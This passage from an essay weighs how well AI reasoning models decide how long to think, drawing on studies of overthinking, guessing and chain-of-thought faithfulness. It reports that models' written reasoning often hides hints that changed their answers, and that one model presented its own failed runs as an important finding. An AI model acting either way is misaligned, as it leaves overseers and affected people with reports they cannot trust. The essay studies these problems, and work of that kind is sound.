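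A long enough table could also give different answers as the time and the prizes changed. Someone who thinks its user still isn't responding to reasons would have to say more about the process. Perhaps a single ability to weigh time against gain should produce the answers, instead of ten billion separate entries. This would be a fact about how the agent works, so she wouldn't have to justify the process to herself.

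Responsiveness also preserves the internalists' correct claim that an agent's own doubts can be reasons. Suppose the saver reads that the advice to save a tenth of one's salary was meant for people with generous company pensions, and she doesn't have one. She now has a reason to think again, and if she ignores it she is deliberating badly, even if a tenth turns out to be the right amount. She needs a justification for her rule because a particular fact has called it into question. If she checks the figures and they look right, she needs to justify how she checked them only if she has a reason to doubt that too.

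## Judging whether an AI system is rational

We could judge whether the saver deliberates well by watching what she does, studying how her mind works or asking for her reasons. The same kinds of evidence exist for AI systems, and they can conflict. A system may stop thinking at the right time by luck, or give a sensible account of its thinking that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

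### Behaviour, mechanism and reasons

An optimality standard measures behaviour, so we can estimate the average payoff of a system's deliberation policy by running the system on many problems and recording its answers and computing time. Russell and Subramanian also begin from an agent's perceptions and actions. They write that what counts first is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". They wanted to leave room for machines that do the right thing without planning or reasoning, and to let designers design a machine's internals in any way that works.

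How a system produces its behaviour matters when conditions change. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished systems that optimise from systems that something else has optimised. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in very well because people designed it well, but it doesn't search for ways to stop a leak. Training can produce a system that searches or one that behaves well without searching. Writing before today's reasoning models existed, Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a system that searches, because it could adapt skilfully to new conditions while pursuing an objective its trainers never intended.

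Two systems can also behave identically in every test and differently afterwards. The agent who hated screwdrivers and the agent who calculated behaved the same way until the prizes grew. If we knew what determines how long a system thinks, we could predict whether it would adjust to such a change.

Stated reasons matter to people who are affected by a decision or have to defend it. Someone who is refused a loan can't run the system a thousand times to estimate its average payoff. But if she learns that it refused her for supposedly missing a payment, she can show that she never missed one. An official who has to defend the refusal also needs to know the reason, and for both of them it must be the reason that actually led to the decision.

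### How reasoning models come to stop

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. A reasoning model "thinks" by writing out some working before it answers, and it stops when it produces a marker that ends the working. This marker is one of the possible next tokens, so at every point in the working the model gives some probability to stopping.

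Training shapes that probability. In a common method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the developers adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce working like that of the successful attempts. If longer working leads to more correct answers, the model learns to write more. Suppose the reward for an attempt is

*R* = *a* − *λt*,

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *t* is the number of thinking tokens and *λ* is a charge for each token. If *λ* is zero, it is worth writing another thousand tokens to raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 90.1%. Tokens that don't help at all lose nothing.

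Some developers train models to think more briefly, and others control the length from outside. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sort the outside methods by when they act. One can decide before the model starts whether it should think at all, cap its tokens, or interrupt it partway. Companies that sell access to models also let customers choose an effort setting, and customers pay for thinking tokens that they may not be able to see. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that in about a third of 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use.

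A reasoning model therefore resembles the habitual looker more than the calculator. It may write "let me check that again", which looks like metareasoning, but this kind of training doesn't require it to estimate the value of checking. It could follow an excellent deliberation policy without making such estimates.

### A program that counts its own overhead

Some earlier programs did estimate the value of thinking. In 2018, Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations*, described a program that scores each available computation and stops when none has a positive score. Ideally, the score would be the expected improvement in the decision, assuming the program computes optimally from then on, minus the cost of all that computation. This is usually too hard to calculate, so the program approximates it with

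*w*₁ × *I*₁ + *w*₂ × *I*₂ + *w*₃ × *I*₃ − *w*₄ × cost.

Here *I*₁ is the value of doing one more computation and then deciding, *I*₂ is the value of knowing everything, and *I*₃ is the value of knowing everything relevant to that computation. The program learns the weights from practice problems.

One of their examples shows why *I*₁ is not enough. An emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits badly costs 20. At first, each city has a 10% chance of serious damage, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and the manager should evacuate. If a simulation shows no serious damage, the chance falls to 5% and the expected cost of not evacuating falls to 1, the same as the cost of evacuating. After a second such result, it falls to about 0.67 and people can stay. The first simulation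 alone does not lower the expected cost of the manager's best choice, so a program that looks only one computation ahead never runs it, even though running two simulations would lower that cost from 1 to about 0.72.

The manager has 24 hours, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The program takes about one millisecond to choose the next simulation when there are 10 cities and about three milliseconds when there are 30. Callaway and colleagues allowed 3.6 seconds per choice to be safe. Even with this overhead, the manager ran at most one fewer simulation and made better decisions than if she had divided the simulations evenly among the cities.

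Mongin objected that no calculation automatically accounts for the resources it uses. This program's scores don't account for the time needed to compute them, but Callaway and colleagues counted that time when they judged the whole program by what it achieved in 24 hours. They didn't count the time spent on training. They note that the method is most useful when the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly, because the training then serves many decisions.

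Explicit metareasoning has since returned in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which describes an agent, built on a language model, that decides what work is worth doing next. Across three leading models and four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the agent beat more direct control in every matched comparison at the main computation budgets. But it also used more of its budget, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work.

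### Too much thinking and too little

Guan and colleagues measured overthinking in six open reasoning models on questions in mathematics, science and programming. They split each model's reasoning into steps of about 256 tokens. After each step, they made the model answer immediately 16 times and recorded how often it was right. When not interrupted, the models used an average of 8,281 thinking tokens per question and answered 71.78% of the questions correctly. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after accuracy first reached its peak, and accuracy ended 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

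Long thinking sometimes did little harm. On one set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On a set of difficult science questions, 61.4% came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

Some of this decline may be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right after each of 30 steps, and its accuracy at each step is measured from 16 answers. There is a 96% chance that at least one step will score 14 out of 16 or better. Accuracy would then seem to peak at 87% or more and fall afterward, even though it was 70% throughout.

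A deeper problem is that we can only find the peak afterwards. In the original box game, always looking was the best policy even though looking never turned out to be the best act. Similarly, a model's checks on its answers will often turn out to have been unnecessary, but this doesn't show that checking was a bad policy. To show that, we would need a better stopping rule that the model could follow without being given the answer.

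In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking, which leaves a correct answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, which replaces it with a wrong one. They mainly tested models that reason about images. When they stopped one model at the first point where it would have answered correctly, its accuracy on the MMStar benchmark rose from 58.5% to 70.8%. This method needs the answer key, so it also counts lucky guesses as correct answers. A model that guessed at random among four options five times would pick the right one at least once 76% of the time. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, and the rate of harmful overthinking was 11% on those and 24% when the model had to write its own answer.

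Caldarella and colleagues found that common ways of stopping models earlier cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. A better policy than simply stopping earlier would have to distinguish the cases in which more thought helps from those in which it hurts.

Models often don't distinguish well between questions where longer reasoning helps and questions where it doesn't. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the length of the reasoning matters mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time, and makes little difference on easy questions or those the model can hardly ever solve. Yet *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) found that turning on reasoning in two small models roughly doubled the typical number of tokens on easy questions, where it improved accuracy only modestly.

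Thinking too little is harder to recognise, because a model that does it can still take a long time. It may drop one promising approach after another without following any of them through. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study of this pattern by Wang and colleagues, in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. We therefore can't judge from the number of tokens alone whether a model should have thought more.

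Extra thinking does not reliably correct a bias either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested four models, and none reliably became less susceptible to cognitive biases as it thought for longer.

*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, but whether a model has thought too much depends on whose losses we count. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person and a model could expect the same gain in accuracy from another step and still value that step differently. The person gives up time and effort to take it. If training didn't penalize the model for using tokens, reasoning at length may be a good policy for earning its training reward but a poor one for the customer paying for the tokens, and the fault would then lie in the reward.

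### Missed mistakes and guesses

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, the two leading models met only 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

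In that round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Checking its work would probably have been worth the extra tokens, if GPT-6 Astra could have recognised the mistake.

A system can also stop too early by guessing. We can measure this by its guessing rate, which is how often, when it fails to answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

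Whether guessing is irrational depends on the price of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If errors carry no penalty, an AI system should always guess. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should be more than 90% sure.

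Two imaginary models each face 100 questions. The bold one gets 60 right and 24 wrong and declines the rest, so its guessing rate is 60% (24 of the 40 questions it didn't get right). The cautious one gets 50 right and 2 wrong, for a rate of 4%. The bold model wins by 60 points to 50 if errors carry no penalty, but loses by 36 to 48 if each error loses a point. A high guessing rate may therefore be a good policy in a quiz but a bad one in a hospital. If someone tells a model the penalty for an error and its guessing doesn't change, that is clearer evidence of irrationality.

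### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%.

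We should expect some of this drop. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. On average, the model earns $97 from four separate jobs worth $25 each, but only about $89 from one $100 job that fails if any of its four steps fails. An optimality standard can account for this difference only if we measure the payoff of the whole job instead of averaging over single answers.

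The variants also help show what a model is responding to. A model that consistently counts the mugs correctly in one picture but miscounts them in a very similar one is probably responding to something other than the number of mugs. If so, it is failing to respond to what makes an answer right, even if its average score is high.

Kelly and colleagues looked for weaknesses, keeping an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Models would therefore probably be more reliable on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols. A model that thinks longer whenever it is in doubt would therefore waste much of that effort when it has misread the picture.

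### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A reasoning model's working can leave out something that changed its answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. When a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint present, they checked whether its working mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Working that left out the hint was longer on average than working that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

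In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers trained models in settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in their working less than 2% of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately whether the second was larger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The same Claude model did not mention most of the hints in Anthropic's test, so no single number measures how faithful a model is.

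The difficulty of the task also matters. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with more complicated hints. When a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint.

Caldarella and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that models depend on their working much more in some tasks than in others. They compared each model's usual accuracy with its accuracy when it had to answer without any working. On MMStar, VL-Rethinker scored 63.0% with working and 62.7% without. On MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams, R1-VL scored 52.8% with working and 26.2% without. The working clearly contributed to many of R1-VL's answers. VL-Rethinker may not have needed it for most of its answers, although the averages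 would also be similar if working corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others.

People accountable for a decision can therefore use a model's stated reason, but they should test it. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is a missed payment, they can delete the missed payment from the application and run the system again. If the system still refuses the loan, the missed payment was not necessary for the refusal. Claims about deliberation can be tested the same way. If a model's stated reason for checking an answer carefully is that an error would have serious consequences, we can change the question so that an error would matter little and see whether the model checks less.

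### Changing the price of thought

We can also give an AI system the test suggested earlier for people in the clicking task. We change the penalty for thinking, without saying how the best strategy changes, and see whether the system adjusts. A system with a single good habit will do well at one penalty level and badly at others. The test doesn't require the system to calculate or justify anything, so it measures whether the system behaves optimally without assuming that it computes the optimum.

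Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, and a system is right 40% of the time without thinking. The first thousand tokens of thinking raise its accuracy by 25 percentage points, and each further thousand adds half as much as the one before. The system should keep thinking as long as the next thousand tokens are worth more than they cost. The table compares the best policy at each token price with a policy of always thinking for 2,000 tokens.

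| Price of 1,000 tokens | Best number of tokens | Average payoff of the best policy | Average payoff of always using 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 4,000 | 78.9 cents | 73.5 cents |
| 10 cents | 2,000 | 57.5 cents | 57.5 cents |
| 20 cents | 1,000 | 45 cents | 37.5 cents |
| 30 cents | 0 | 40 cents | 17.5 cents |

If we tested the system only at 10 cents, we would conclude that its policy was perfect.

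To run the test, an experimenter first has to learn how much thinking helps. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes giving models reasoning budgets at random, which would show the benefit without relying on how long each model chose to think. The experimenter's instructions should then state the price of thinking and explain that the final score subtracts it, because a model can't respond to a bill that only its customer sees.

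Putting a price on thinking is more informative than setting a maximum number of tokens, because a price makes a system give something up to keep thinking. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, raising the maximum made only Claude think for longer. The other models may have had no use for the extra tokens, or they may have been insensitive to the limit.

The experimenter should also multiply both the price of thinking and the prize by ten. The best amount of thinking stays the same, so a system that thinks much less is reacting to the large numbers and not to the trade-off. She should mix easy, difficult and hopeless questions to see which thinking the system cuts when the price rises. A good system should first cut the thinking that helps least, instead of shortening everything by the same proportion.

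The evidence suggests that many models would do poorly. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a result by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models respond only weakly to the number of points a question is worth when they divide a shared token budget. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions. These studies vary the value of answers or limit the total budget, which comes close to changing the price per token. A model that gives a one-point question as many tokens as an equally hard ten-point question would probably not respond to a higher price per token either.

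Training may help. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) teach models to predict how much computation a problem will need and decide whether it is worth attempting, then train them to handle several problems within a strict token limit. But a model could learn to respond well only to the budgets it met in training, so the experimenter should also test it on budgets well outside that range.

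Even a program that explicitly weighs the penalty for each computation can be tuned to one size of penalty. For one task, Callaway and colleagues worked out which mixture of values best approximated the true value of thinking. When the penalty was very small, the best mixture gave most weight to the value of knowing everything. When the penalty was a hundred times larger, it used only the value of the next computation. A program that kept the first set of weights would include the penalty in its calculation but could still respond badly if the penalty changed a lot.

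A system that adjusts at once is somewhat like Joan, who could tell immediately that a power tool made the screwed-down lids worth opening. One that adjusts only after seeing its scores is more like Fay. Neither result shows that the system has calculated the best policy, since a large enough lookup table could contain the right response to every price. But if the system adjusts to many prices that nobody prepared it for, we have good evidence that it responds to the value of thinking.

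### Asking more of machines than of people

Some people will want an AI system to do more than pass such a test. They may want it to justify how long it thought, then justify the method behind that justification, and so on. People can't do this. Even Joan could defend her policy for only a few steps, so it would be inconsistent to require it only of machines.

More levels of justification would also be weak evidence. Each would be more text from the same model, and the experiments with hints show that such text can leave out what drove the answer. If developers rewarded models for justifications that satisfy evaluators, training would favour justifications that sound convincing, whether or not they were true.

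One better reason to hold AI to a stricter standard is that a single model can make decisions for a great many people. Suppose 1,000 savers each have a different adviser, and each adviser has a 2% chance of using a rule that ruins the client's retirement. About 20 savers will be ruined. If all 1,000 rely on one model with a 2% chance of using such a rule, the expected number is still 20, but there is a 2% chance that all of them are ruined. Relatives and public pensions can support 20 people much more easily than 1,000, so it is reasonable to demand a smaller chance of error from the model than from any one adviser.

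The best argument is based on a rule we already apply to people, which is to ask for a justification when there is a particular reason for doubt.

We trust an accountant to add up a restaurant bill because people who can do difficult sums can nearly always do easy ones. Kelly and colleagues found that this inference is unsafe for AI models, which can solve very hard problems and still miscount the mugs in a picture. The reasons that models write down are also an uncertain guide to what drove their answers. We can trust the accountant without more evidence as long as we have no particular reason for doubt, but these are particular reasons to doubt the model, so we need more evidence about it.

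A defender of parity could point out that people are unreliable too, and that their explanations of their own choices may be wrong. Where we have such evidence about people, we should check them more carefully as well. But long experience of working with people has taught us much more about how they fail, and models are easier to examine. Guan and colleagues could return a model to the same point in its working and make it answer 16 times, which nobody can do with a person.

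The stricter standard that follows from these arguments requires more reliability, tests under a wider range of prices and conditions, and stated reasons that hold up when checked. Evaluators can assess all of this from outside, and the system doesn't need to justify its procedure to itself at any level. How much testing is enough depends on how much harm an error would do and how much another test would probably reveal, so the evaluators need a deliberation policy of their own.
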